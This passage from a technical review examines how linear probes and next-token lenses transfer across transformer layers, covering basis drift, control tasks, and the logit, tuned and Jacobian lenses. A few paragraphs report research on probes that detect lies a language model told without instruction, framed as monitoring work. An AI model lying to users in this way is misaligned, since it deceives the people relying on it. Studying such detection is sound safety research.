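| Early peak, then collapse | Which of the known speakers is talking | 99.7% at layer 6, 1.6% at layer 24, 0.4% at layer 48 (chance is 0.2%) | Rahul and colleagues |
| High from early on | Speaker's gender | F1 score of 0.998 at layers 8 and 48 | Rahul and colleagues |
| Rise to a plateau at mid-depth | Most abstract hidden symbol tested | Levels off around the middle layer | Parley |
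| Rise, then a mild decline | Factual correctness | Peaks at 21 to 52% of depth, then falls by 0.07 to 0.12 | *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* |
| Steady rise | Whether the model will refuse or answer wrongly | Highest at the last of 28 layers | Kazei |

Probe accuracy for fine details of the input, such as the speaker's identity or the exact word, tends to peak in early layers and then fall. Accuracy rises later for properties that the model has to work out from context. For example, probes for places and dates improve over the early layers and level off around the middle, according to work cited in *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026). Accuracy for properties of the model's next output can keep rising through the last layer.

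These tendencies have many exceptions. In Gemma-4-12B, the pitch of the voice and the speaker's identity are both details of the input, but probe performance fell more slowly with depth for pitch. Probes for pitch had an R² of 0.93 at layer 4, 0.46 at layer 24 and 0.24 at layer 48.

A decline in probe accuracy at later layers doesn't prove that the model has deleted the information, which may survive in a form that linear probes can't read. Either way, a linear probe transferred from an earlier layer will work poorly there. At layer 24 of Gemma-4-12B, for example, even a newly trained linear probe could barely identify the speaker, so a probe trained at layer 6 would have almost no signal to use.

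### A flat curve does not imply a fixed direction

If the probe trained at each layer scores 100% on that layer, the property is linearly readable at every layer, but the probes may use different directions. In the following invented example, there are two dimensions and four equally common activations, and the model swaps the two coordinates between layers 10 and 20.

| Class | Layer 10 | Added by the layers between | Layer 20 |
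|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Positive | (1, −1) | (−2, 2) | (−1, 1) |
| Negative | (−1, 1) | (2, −2) | (1, −1) |
| Negative | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) |

At layer 10, the first coordinate gives the class, so a probe with weights (1, 0) and a threshold of zero is right every time. At layer 20, the second coordinate gives the class, and a probe with weights (0, 1) is right every time.

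| Probe | Tested at layer 10 | Tested at layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained at layer 10 | 100% | 50% |
| Trained at layer 20 | 50% | 100% |

The transferred probe reads a coordinate unrelated to the class. Its AUROC is also 0.5, so changing the threshold wouldn't help. A layer sweep records only the two scores of 100%, which would be the same if the model had not changed the activations. In a model with thousands of dimensions, every layer could encode the class in a different coordinate and the curve would still be flat.

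Saturated curves can hide changes in real models too. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that a full probe scored 100% at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model that processes images and text, but a probe restricted to a single axis was informative only in the first 16 layers.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) reports a similar result for two versions of Qwen3-0.6B, one of which was trained further with reinforcement learning. Probes that distinguished reasoning problems from factual questions had an AUROC of 1.00 in both versions, but the cosine between the two versions' probe directions averaged about 0.45. This comparison is between checkpoints, not layers, and a plain cosine doesn't show how well a probe from one would work on the other without retraining. Measuring such transfer between layers requires testing each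 probe at layers other than the one it was trained on, which the study of preference probes in Gemma-3-27B also did.

### Probe capacity and control tasks

A probe can also score well by learning the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this with a control task, which gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can succeed only by recognising words and memorising their labels. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

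They tested probes for parts of speech on ELMo, a language model older than BERT with two recurrent layers.

| Probe | ELMo layer | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The small network was 0.1 points more accurate but far more able to memorise. In the linear rows, which matter more for layer sweeps, layer 1 is slightly more accurate than layer 2 but much less selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read at layer 1 and that the probe uses it as a shortcut. An early peak in an accuracy curve may therefore reflect easier memorisation.

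Selectivity also needs careful interpretation. Li and Subramani found values of 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection in most languages and close to zero for lemmas. A word's form nearly determines its lemma, so the lemma task mostly requires recognising words, and a control task of the same kind can hardly be much harder.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects more generally to the design of control tasks, because they give a word the same label everywhere. The best solution is therefore memorisation, unlike in real language, where a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how short an encoding of the labels can be, given the activations. This measure penalises probes that are complex or need a lot of data, and it avoids the need to tune the probe for selectivity.

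A control should rule out the shortcut that a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a chain of reasoning would recover the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early positions in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The paper compared each probe with a control whose labels were shuffled among activations at the same position, so position alone could not explain a probe's advantage over its control. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

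Regularisation, which keeps a probe's weights small or otherwise limits it, can reduce memorisation. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, restricting the linear probe's weight matrix to rank 10 lowered accuracy on the control task from 71.2 to 64.0 and on the real task by only 0.2 points. Dropout, which sets random inputs to zero during training, did not reliably help the neural network probes.

If activations grow longer with depth, a fixed penalty on squared weights restrains late-layer probes less than early ones. When activations triple in length, weights one third as large produce the same scores and incur one ninth of the penalty. Rahul and colleagues avoided this by standardising the activations at each layer.

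### Token position and the choice of the best layer

Probe accuracy can peak in early or late layers depending on which tokens the probe reads. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, tested 25 mostly small text models on 13 datasets. When they averaged activations over all tokens, the best layer was early in 61.1% of runs. When they read a special token that summarizes the text, the best layer was late in 66.8% of runs. The average includes evidence from individual words from the early layers on, but that evidence has to reach the summary token through attention.

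Choosing the highest point on a curve also exaggerates performance. Suppose that probes at 29 layers all make random predictions on 100 test examples, split evenly between two classes. Each probe has an expected accuracy of 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If their errors are independent, the best of the 29 will score about 60% on average. Probes at neighbouring layers make similar errors, which usually reduces this bias but doesn't eliminate it.

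Kazei compared the probe at the best of 29 layers with the best of four classifiers that used only features of the question, such as its words and topic. The probe scored 2.4 points higher at predicting whether the answer would be correct, but this lead was within the variation between test folds. The curve peaked in the middle of the network, but because the lead was so small, the peak is weak evidence that the middle layers contain any information about correctness beyond what can be inferred from the question. The probe had a more convincing lead of 7.4 points at telling refusals from wrong answers.

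Odonnat and colleagues used test accuracy to choose the best locations from about 250 candidates per model, and they present the results as upper bounds. They also derived their 60% rule from the same models they evaluated it on. The improvement at the MLP input appeared in all nine models, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could be smaller on new models.

It is safer to choose the layer using validation data and report its score on separate test data. Rahul and colleagues also gave the range of layers that reached at least 95% of the peak score. This was layers 3 to 8 for speaker identity and layers 2 to 13 for voicing (whether the vocal cords are vibrating), so the exact layer of either peak means little.

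## How well do probes trained at one layer work at others?

In the transfer matrices published so far, probes work well across a run of neighbouring layers, sometimes more than half of the model, but poorly between early and late layers. Such matrices are rare because most layer sweeps test each probe only at the layer it was trained on. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* includes one of the most detailed, and also tests at which layers changing the activations still affects the model's behaviour.

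### Preferences in Gemma-3-27B

The researchers gave Gemma-3-27B many pairs of tasks and let it choose which task in each pair to complete. They used its choices to calculate a utility for each task, which is higher for tasks the model prefers. They trained ridge regressions, which are linear regressions with a penalty on large weights, to predict a task's utility from the activation at the token that ends the user's message. They trained on 4,000 tasks, used another 1,000 to set the penalty and tested on a further 1,000.

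They fitted these probes at 20 layers, from layer 2 to layer 59 of the model's 62. The correlation between predicted and measured utilities was already about 0.6 at layer 2. It levelled off between layers 26 and 35, with a peak of 0.825 at layer 32, and then declined slowly. Probes that read a nearby token, which names the assistant as the next speaker, produced almost the same curve and peaked at 0.835 at layer 29.

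The researchers then compared every pair of layers by measuring the cosine similarity between the two probes' weights and by running each probe on the other layer's activations.

| Layers compared | Direction cosine | Predictions after transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring tested layers, both late | At least 0.8 | Close to native performance |
| Any two layers from 29 to 59 | At least 0.5 | Close to native performance |
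| One from 2 to 17, the other from 29 to 59 | Close to 0 | Poor in both directions |

The block of good transfer begins at about layer 26, slightly before the late family of similar directions. Within this block, two probes can point up to about 60 degrees apart and still predict utilities almost equally well. This is because, as with two-class probes, the transferred probe's correlation with the true utilities equals that of the best probe at the test layer, multiplied by the covariance-weighted cosine between the two probes. If the best probe has a correlation of 0.80 and the transferred one has 0.76, their weighted cosine is 0.95, whatever their plain cosine is.

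For the same reason, the near-zero cosines between early and late layers are weak evidence on their own that the probes differ. When the researchers trained probes on seven personas at layer 32, the cosines between the probes averaged only 0.09, but a probe trained on one persona predicted another persona's utilities with an average correlation of about 0.44. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports a similar result for deception probes at layer 40 of a Llama model, where the plain cosine explained 19% of the variation in transfer between datasets and the weighted cosine explained 82%. The poor predictions between early and late layers are therefore stronger evidence than the cosines.

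The study concludes that Gemma represents preference along one axis, which stays stable through "most of the network". Its matrices support a narrower claim. The late block, layers 26 to 59, makes up about 55% of the model, so "most" is only just accurate. Probes can also read preferences in the early layers, with correlations of 0.6 or more, but they use directions that don't work later. Even within the late block, the probe weights rotate considerably, although the probes' predictions remain similar.

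Since the matrix records only correlations, it also doesn't show whether a threshold chosen at layer 32 would still be right at layer 50.

### Board positions, token identity and syntax

Older evidence comes from OthelloGPT, an eight-layer transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from the earlier moves. Linear probes on its activations can classify each of the 64 squares as empty, occupied by the player about to move, or occupied by the opponent.

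In the student research report *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin (2024) trained a probe at every layer but published transfer results only for all the probes tested at layer 6 and for the layer-6 probe tested at every layer. Probes from the other layers all scored higher at layer 6 than at the layers they were trained on. The layer-6 probe matched the probes trained at the early layers when tested there, but scored clearly lower at layers 7 and 8 than the probes trained there.

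A probe can become more accurate when moved to a later layer because the board becomes easier to read with depth. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) found that native accuracy in their own version of the model rose from 90.8% at layer 1 to 99.5% at layer 6 and stayed there through layer 8. Native probes at layers 5 to 8 of Baldwin's model were also all more than 97% accurate. The layer-6 probe's drop at layers 7 and 8 therefore came from its weights or offsets, not from lost information.

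Transfer between layer 6 and the last two layers was also asymmetric, since the probes from layers 7 and 8 worked well at layer 6. Baldwin suggested that the board representation might change as the model computes its final list of legal moves. If the last layers write new content partly along the old board directions, that content adds noise to the layer-6 probe's scores. Probes trained at layers 7 and 8 would have learned directions that avoid this noise, and those directions may still work well at layer 6, where the new content is absent.

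*On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) found the same kind of asymmetry in BERT. The researchers trained linear maps at layers 1, 6, 11 and 12 to recover the input token from its activation, then tested them at all other layers. The maps transferred considerably worse to later layers than to earlier ones. Small neural networks showed the same pattern but transferred less well overall, probably because they had overfitted to the layers they were trained on.

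Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, found less direct evidence that the last layer of an Othello model differs from the rest. They trained eight-layer models on a mix of ordinary Othello and a version with the same rules but different tokens for the squares. Using data from all layers, they fitted a single rotation to map one version's activations to the other's. Applying it at any layer except the eighth let the model predict the other version's moves almost perfectly. The rotation maps between games, not layers, but it would be unlikely to work at so many layers if the two games' representations changed from layer to layer in unrelated ways.

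The table shows what these studies found about transfer between layers of the same model.

| Model | Property | Where transfer is good | Asymmetry | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B, 62 layers | Utility of a task | Among layers 26 to 59 | Early-to-late and late-to-early transfer are both poor | *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* |
| OthelloGPT, 8 layers | Contents of each square | Between layer 6 and layers 1 to 5 | Probes from layers 7 and 8 work at layer 6, but the layer-6 probe drops at 7 and 8 | Baldwin |
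| BERT, 12 layers | Identity of the input token | Better towards earlier layers | Considerably worse towards later layers | *On Identifiability in Transformers* |

Neuroscientists make the same kind of table by training a classifier on brain activity at one moment and testing it at others. *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (2016), a tutorial on the method, notes that accuracy normally falls systematically as the gap between training and testing times grows.

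*Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (2026) adapted this design to a language model reading Greek sentences. It trained one probe on activations pooled from layers 20 to 31 and tested it separately at layers 0 to 19. The result is harder to interpret than a row of a transfer matrix because one probe was fitted to 12 layers at once. Native accuracy for sentence type also fell towards chance in the final layers, so some of the training data for that probe contained little signal, which may partly explain any poor accuracy at early layers.

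### Do early and late probes read the same thing?

Poor transfer between early and late layers could mean that the model moves the same content to a new direction (basis drift). It could also mean that the early and late probes detect different properties that both happen to predict the labels.

There is good evidence that the property truth probes detect changes between layers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements without the word "not". The probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. But on negated statements at the same layers, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to zero, meaning that they almost always scored false statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers handled negation well.

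The early probes scored negated statements as if the "not" were absent, so they would score "Paris is not in France" as true. An early probe and a middle-layer probe would both have near-perfect native performance on the original statements, but only the middle-layer probe would track truth in negated ones.

Deception probes show a milder version of this. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) trained probes at five layers on lies that a model told without instruction, and tested each probe at its own layer. Accuracy on further uninstructed lies was 0.91 to 0.93 at all five layers. Accuracy on instructed lies was 0.87 at layer 20, 0.82 at layer 25 and 0.97 to 0.98 at layers 30 to 40. How well a probe generalises to other data can therefore change with depth even when its accuracy on the kind of data it was trained on stays nearly constant.

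The preference probes could have a similar problem. At layer 32, the researchers removed the probe's direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated both steps with each new probe. The new probes predicted the utilities of held-out tasks almost as well as the first one. But when the researchers left a whole topic out of training, only the first direction predicted the utilities of that topic's tasks well. The other directions mostly carried information about particular topics.

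A layer-2 probe could likewise reach a correlation of 0.6 by detecting that a task involves mathematics or a harmful request, without detecting any preference. The layer-by-layer comparisons can't rule this out because their held-out tasks came from the same mix of topics. Recomputing the transfer matrix with whole topics held out would show how much of the early-layer performance depends on topic.

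Correcting for a change of basis before testing a probe can separate the two explanations. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) did this between different models. For each pair of layers, it fitted an alignment from one model's activations to the other's without using labels from the second model. It then transferred probes for five safety-related concepts from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to a 14-billion-parameter one. The average AUROC scores were as follows.

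| Layer in the smaller model | Tested at 12 | Tested at 24 | Tested at 36 | Tested at 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 14 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| 21 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The layer-7 probes still did badly at the last layer of the larger model, even though the method was meant to correct for the change of basis. With Mistral-7B as the target, they scored only 0.59 to 0.63 at every layer, while probes from layer 14 scored 0.85 to 0.88. These results would be expected if early probes detect partly different content, but they don't prove it, because the alignment may also be less accurate between less similar layers and the models themselves differ.

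### Layers where the model can no longer change its choice

Successful transfer shows that a probe can read a property at the new layer, but not that the model uses it there. To find where the preference vector affects Gemma's choices, the researchers added it to the activations of one task's tokens and subtracted it from the other's. At layer 23, as they varied the added vector from −6% to +6% of the average activation norm, the probability of choosing the first task rose from about 0.01 to about 0.99. The effect was concentrated in layers 17 to 26, mostly before the block of layers where probes transfer well, and it collapsed above layer 35.

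A second experiment looked at the token that ends the user's message, where the probes read their input:

1. The researchers showed the model the same two tasks in both orders.
2. They copied the activation at this token from one run into the other, at a single layer.
3. They checked whether the model switched to the other task.

Copying had almost no effect up to layer 24. It changed more than half of the choices at layers 28 to 34, and almost none from layer 35 onwards, because other parts of the model had already read the choice from this token by then. Probes could still predict utilities at this token up to layer 59. A probe that transfers from layer 32 to layer 50 therefore goes from a layer where changing the activation often changes the choice to one where it almost never does.

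Hazineh and colleagues found the same thing in Othello. Native probes were 99.5% accurate at the last two layers, but editing the board state there had no effect on the next move. Edits worked best in the middle layers. Baldwin replaced the entire board representation at one layer at a time and likewise got the cleanest results at layers 4 and 5, although the board was most readable at layer 6.

Even when adding a direction at the right layer can change a model's choices, the model may not need that direction to make them. When the preference study removed the preference vector from Gemma's activations, 98–99% of choices stayed the same, including at layer 23, where adding the vector had the largest effect. The study suggests that the model spreads the computation over many other directions.

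Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that a probe's direction can steer the model either. In Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe's correlation with utilities was 0.946, but adding and subtracting its direction changed the probability of a choice by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. The Qwen experiment was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks. Its result matters more for steering a model than for monitoring, which only requires reading a property.

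### How far concept directions rotate

*Geometric Evolution Maps* measures basis drift by following directions from layer to layer. It covers 17 concepts, such as sentiment, negation and deception, in 29 language models with up to 14 billion parameters. For almost every concept it uses 250 pairs of sentences, one that expresses the concept and one that doesn't. The method divides a model into regions separately for each concept:

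1. At every layer, subtract the average activation of the sentences without the concept from the average of those with it. The direction of this difference, δ, is the concept's direction at that layer.
2. Divide the length of δ by the square root of the total within-class variance, summed over all coordinates. This gives a separation score for the layer.
3. Find the peaks of the score across depth and place a boundary at the low point between each pair of neighbouring peaks.

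The regions, which the paper calls concept allocation zones, cover the whole model, with an average of 2.21 per concept in each model. Unlike d′, the separation score counts variance in directions that a probe would ignore, so a low score doesn't mean a probe would do badly.

A concept's direction at the last layer of a region had an average cosine of 0.285 with its direction at the first layer, an angle of about 73 degrees. The cosine was below 0.5 in 91.5% of the 493 combinations of concept and model. Where the direction changed fastest, the average cosine between neighbouring layers was 0.62.

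For a probe that uses δ as its weights, these cosines have a direct effect on transfer. Compared with the later layer's own probe of this kind, the earlier probe keeps a share of the separation d′ equal to

cosine × (spread along the later direction / spread along the earlier direction)

where spread is the within-class standard deviation of the later layer's activations. If the two spreads are equal and the later probe has a d′ of 3, a cosine of 0.285 lowers AUROC from 0.98 to 0.73. If the activations vary only a third as much along the earlier direction, AUROC stays at about 0.97. A large rotation therefore makes poor transfer likely but doesn't determine the score.

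In most models, the rotation is too large to be estimation noise alone. When the paper split the sentence pairs in half and estimated each direction from each half at the same layer, the two estimates had an average cosine of 0.970 in seven models. But that check used the layer with the highest separation, and directions at the start of a region are probably noisier. In Gemma-2-2B, the cosine was only 0.760 even at the best layer, and the paper estimates that this model needs about 15 times as many sentence pairs as GPT-2 for equally stable directions.

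The average also depends on where the method places region boundaries, because directions can rotate more over longer regions. The correlation between a region's length and its cosine was −0.53. The cosines are absolute values, so a complete reversal would count as no rotation, even though it would reverse a transferred probe's ranking of the examples.

### Does it help to wait until the direction settles?

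The paper proposes taking a concept's direction at the last layer of its region, once it has "settled", and using it at the next layer. For this to work, the direction should change little across the boundary. The average cosine similarity across the boundary was 0.906, but 45% of the regions end at the model's last layer, where the method compares a direction with itself and always gets 1. For the remaining regions, the average was 0.828, and only about half were above 0.85. The direction therefore still changes at the boundary, though less than the average change per layer within regions.

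To test the proposal, the paper removed the settled direction from the activations just after each region and measured how much this reduced the separation between the two classes at the model's final layer. It treats a larger reduction as a better result.

| What the settled direction competed against | Wins |
|---|---|
| Directions taken and removed at the separation peaks | 341 of 493 (69%) |
| One direction removed at one layer, matched in depth to the first region's end | 361 of 382 (95%) |
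| As many directions, removed at layers of similar depth | 263 of 493 (53%) |
| Directions from randomly placed layers, in 13 models | 169 of 221 (76%) |

The first comparison favours the settled direction partly because it acts at a later layer, so the model has less opportunity to rebuild the concept. The control behind the 95% result was flawed because it removed a direction at one layer, while the proposed method removed one at an average of 2.57 layers. With the number and depth of layers matched, the advantage was no larger than chance would produce. The second version of the paper withdraws the earlier claim and attributes the remaining advantage over the peak to depth.

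The comparison with random layers is more favourable, but it doesn't control for depth, and in three of the 13 models fewer than half of the tests were favourable. The results were particularly poor in GPT-2, where removing the settled direction increased separation for 12 of 17 concepts.

Probes also perform no better at the settled layer. In six models, the paper trained difference-of-means probes at the separation peak and at the settled layer, just after the region. Their AUROC on held-out sentences differed by only about 0.006, which is within measurement uncertainty. Each probe was tested at the layer where it was trained, so the result isn't evidence against basis drift, but it gives little reason to prefer the settled layer for a new probe.

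The evidence that directions rotate between layers is thus much stronger than the evidence that rotation ends at a special layer. The paper compares each settled direction only with the layer just beyond its region, and doesn't measure whether the direction lasts until the output. The late block in Gemma-3-27B shows that a usable direction can persist for more than 30 layers, but that result covers only one property in one model.

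Averaging scores over many layers avoids having to choose one, but *The Geometry of Lies* found that the average over 16 layers did worse than layer 40 alone for every direction it applied without training on the target task. The average did beat a randomly chosen layer on average, so it may be a reasonable choice when there is no labelled data for selecting a layer.

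## How well does the model's final word-prediction readout work at earlier layers?

The unembedding reads a model's next-token prediction from its last layer, so applying it to earlier layers is a case of layer transfer. It has a separate weight vector for each token in the vocabulary, so it works like tens of thousands of linear probes trained together at the last layer. Its results at earlier layers form the bottom row of a transfer matrix. In GPT-2, the unembedding gives sensible predictions from about the middle of the model onward. In several other models, it fails until much later layers, and researchers have developed ways to correct the activations before applying it.

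### The logit lens

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced this method in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*, under the name "logit lens". Logits are the scores that a model computes before converting them into probabilities. For an activation x(l) at layer l, the logit lens computes

softmax(W · Norm(x(l)))

where Norm is the model's final normalisation step, W is the unembedding matrix and softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. At the last layer, this is the model's actual prediction. At an earlier layer, it is the prediction the model would make if all the remaining layers added nothing.

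The main example was the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers, 1,600 dimensions and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The first few layers gave either nonsense or simple guesses, such as words of the right part of speech. By the middle layers, the model's final top token usually ranked high, and the later layers mostly refined the ranking. For instance, after "model with 175", an early guess was "million", but the model finally predicted a comma. These observations came from a handful of short passages, so they don't show how common the pattern is.

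The readout almost never returned the input token, even at early layers. The distribution after the first layer was already closer to the final output than to the input, as measured by KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Some trace of the input remained, since at many positions its token still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000, and rare words such as "plasma" ranked much higher.

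The transformer's design doesn't guarantee that the logit lens will work. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a model could rotate its activations at every layer and still make the same predictions, but the unembedding could not then decode the earlier layers. The post gives two reasons why GPT-2 might keep a single basis. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so content stays in place unless a layer changes it. Training also penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

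### Where the logit lens fails

By 2021, nostalgebraist had found that the logit lens extracted little from the GPT-Neo models. Belrose and colleagues confirmed this for GPT-Neo-2.7B, where in one example the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. They found similar problems in BLOOM and OPT-125M, where the lens often returned the input token instead of a plausible next token in more than half of the layers.

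The lens was also biased towards certain tokens, as shown by comparing its average prediction over a large sample of text with the model's average final prediction. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averages was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, it was only 0.0068 bits between the average final predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models tested, which have 160 million and 12 billion parameters.

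They proposed two causes. First, the later layers may add a vector whose mean is far from zero. The logit lens leaves this vector out, so its input has the wrong mean. The second cause is basis drift, which they called "representational drift". Work on next-token readouts got the term from them.

A toy model with two tokens and two dimensions shows how the causes differ. The model has no normalisation, and its unembedding direction is (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog". At the last layer, a text that should continue with "cat" has the activation (3, 1), and one that should continue with "dog" has (1, 3).

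| What the later layers do | "Cat" text at the early layer | "Dog" text at the early layer | Logit lens predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add (4, 0) to every activation | (−1, 1) | (−3, 3) | dog, dog |
| Swap the two coordinates | (1, 3) | (3, 1) | dog, cat |

In the first row, the lens is biased towards "dog", and adding the constant (4, 0) before reading corrects both predictions. In the second row, no constant can correct both, and the readout needs a change of basis. The first case corresponds to the moved mean of an ordinary probe, and the second to the changed angle.

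Belrose and colleagues inferred drift mainly from the covariance matrices of the activations, which became less similar as the distance between layers grew. In Pythia 12B, two dimensions with extreme values appeared at layer 4 and dominated the comparison. After the researchers removed them, similarity declined smoothly with distance. The final layer's covariance often differed sharply from that of the layers before it, which would be a particular problem for a readout built for the final layer.

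This evidence for drift is indirect, because a covariance matrix doesn't show what any direction represents. If later layers write new content in unused directions and leave the old content alone, the covariance changes even though no feature has moved.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects for both causes by changing each activation before the unembedding reads it:

softmax(W · Norm(A(l)x(l) + b(l)))

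Here A(l) is a learned matrix that can change the basis, and b(l) is a learned vector that can correct the mean. Together they form the translator for layer l. Belrose and colleagues fit one for each layer as follows:

1. Run text through the model, whose own weights stay fixed, and record the activation at layer l and the model's final probabilities.
2. Start with a translator that changes nothing, so that the tuned lens begins as the logit lens.
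3. Apply the translator, the final normalisation and the unembedding to the activation.
4. Adjust A(l) and b(l) to reduce the KL divergence between the result and the model's final probabilities.

Each translator is trained to match the model's own prediction, whether or not it is correct, so training doesn't push the translator to learn facts about language that the model hasn't learned. Training takes 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens. Training a full set of translators took less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

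In models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the next token much better than the logit lens, with much less bias. It also worked on BLOOM and GPT-Neo. To check whether the tuned lens relied on information the model uses, the researchers removed individual directions from the activations at layer 18 of Pythia 410M. The more a direction's removal changed the lens's output, the more it tended to change the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

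### Transfer penalties in Pythia 12B

Each translator belongs to one layer, so the tuned lens can fill a whole transfer matrix. Belrose and colleagues trained translators for Pythia 12B, the largest Pythia model, and ran each one on the activations of the other layers. They measured the loss as cross-entropy, which is high when a readout gives the next token a low probability. The transfer penalty from layer a to layer b is

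penalty(a → b) = loss of translator a at layer b − loss of translator a at layer a

The penalties were low overall and lowest between neighbouring layers. They rose as the covariances of the two layers became less similar, with a rank correlation of −0.78. Another experiment suggests that neighbouring layers share much of their basis. The researchers removed the layers of Pythia 6.9B one at a time, passing the removed layer's input unchanged to the next layer. Only removing the first layer did serious damage, which fits nostalgebraist's observation that the first layer changes the activations abruptly.

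The penalties were also asymmetric, and were higher for moves away from the layers with the extreme dimensions. Those dimensions may be part of the reason, but the way the penalty is defined also produces this kind of asymmetry. Later layers allow better predictions even when each layer uses its own translator, so moving a translator to an earlier layer raises its loss for a reason unrelated to the basis, and moving it to a later layer can lower its loss. The invented example below has the same mismatch in both directions.

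| Translator | Loss at its own layer | Loss at the other layer | Transfer penalty | Excess over the other layer's own translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 5.0 | 3.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Late | 3.0 | 5.5 | +2.5 | 0.5 |

The last column compares translators within one column of the transfer matrix and is symmetric here. In Pythia 12B, only the earliest layers lack the extreme dimensions, so both explanations predict higher penalties for moves towards those layers. Subtracting the native loss at the test layer would show how much of the asymmetry remains.

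### Copying an activation or mapping it

The tuned lens only maps activations to the final layer. In *Jump to Conclusions*, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) tested how well an activation at an earlier layer could substitute for the one at a later layer, for every pair of layers in GPT-2 and BERT. They compared copying the vector unchanged, as the logit lens does, with multiplying it by a matrix fitted by linear regression to predict the later activation. They fitted the matrices on 9,000 Wikipedia sentences, using one random position from each, and tested them on another 3,000.

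The first measure was R², averaged over all coordinates of the later activation. The fitted map scored higher than copying throughout both models. In BERT, copying failed completely between most pairs of layers. This may be because BERT normalises the stream itself after each addition, whereas GPT-2 normalises only what each layer reads from it.

The growth of activations across layers could explain some of copying's low R² in GPT-2. The main GPT-2 model in this study was GPT2-XL, whose activations grow by about 4.5% per layer over much of the network. Over 20 layers, this makes activations 2.4 times as long. If nothing else changed and every coordinate averaged zero, a copied vector would point in the right direction but have an R² of 0.66.

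The next test compared predictions, where differences in activation length matter much less because GPT-2 normalises the final activation before the unembedding. The researchers moved activations to the last layer, either with a fitted map or by copying, and checked whether the resulting top token was among the top k tokens of the model's real prediction. For early layers of GPT-2, the fitted maps succeeded 28 to 45% of the time when k was 1 and 62 to 82% of the time when k was 10. Up to layer 44, they scored more than 20 percentage points higher than copying when k was 1. In the first ten layers of BERT, copying scored close to zero for every k tested, while the fitted maps scored 8 to 52%.

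These maps also worked on kinds of text they were not fitted on. When the researchers fitted them on news articles and tested them on Wikipedia, or the reverse, the score for the top token fell by 5.5 to 8% on average in a 24-layer GPT-2 and hardly changed in BERT.

However, that relation includes more than a change of basis. Suppose later layers tend to add "mentions Paris" whenever an early activation contains "French text". Linear regression will learn to add the second feature whenever the first is present, even if the direction for French text never moves. The gap between mapping and copying is good evidence that the last layer's readout fits earlier activations poorly, but it overstates basis drift if some of the improvement comes from predicting what later layers will add. The tuned lens can gain an advantage over the logit lens in the same way.

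### The Jacobian lens

Researchers at Anthropic ran into this problem when they wanted to read the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), they found that the tuned lens tended to "skip ahead" to the model's final answer. They built a different correction, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, from the network's own derivatives:

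1. Run a prompt through the model and choose the activation at one layer and one token position.
2. Calculate how much a small change in each of its coordinates would change each coordinate of the final activations, at the same position and at all later ones. The matrix of these rates of change is called the Jacobian.
3. Average the Jacobians over positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens. This gives one matrix J(l) per layer.
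4. Read an activation by computing softmax(W · Norm(J(l)x(l))).

If J(l) is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the method is the logit lens. Averaging is meant to separate what an activation generally disposes the model to say from its effect in one particular text. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers took the derivatives at the second-to-last layer because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readouts.

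In the toy model, the J-lens corrects the swap of coordinates, because its matrix swaps them too. But it can't correct the added constant. The derivative of a constant is zero, so J(l) is the identity matrix and the lens still predicts "dog" for both texts. The tuned lens can correct both errors. For this reason alone, the J-lens should be worse than the tuned lens at matching the model's next-token predictions.

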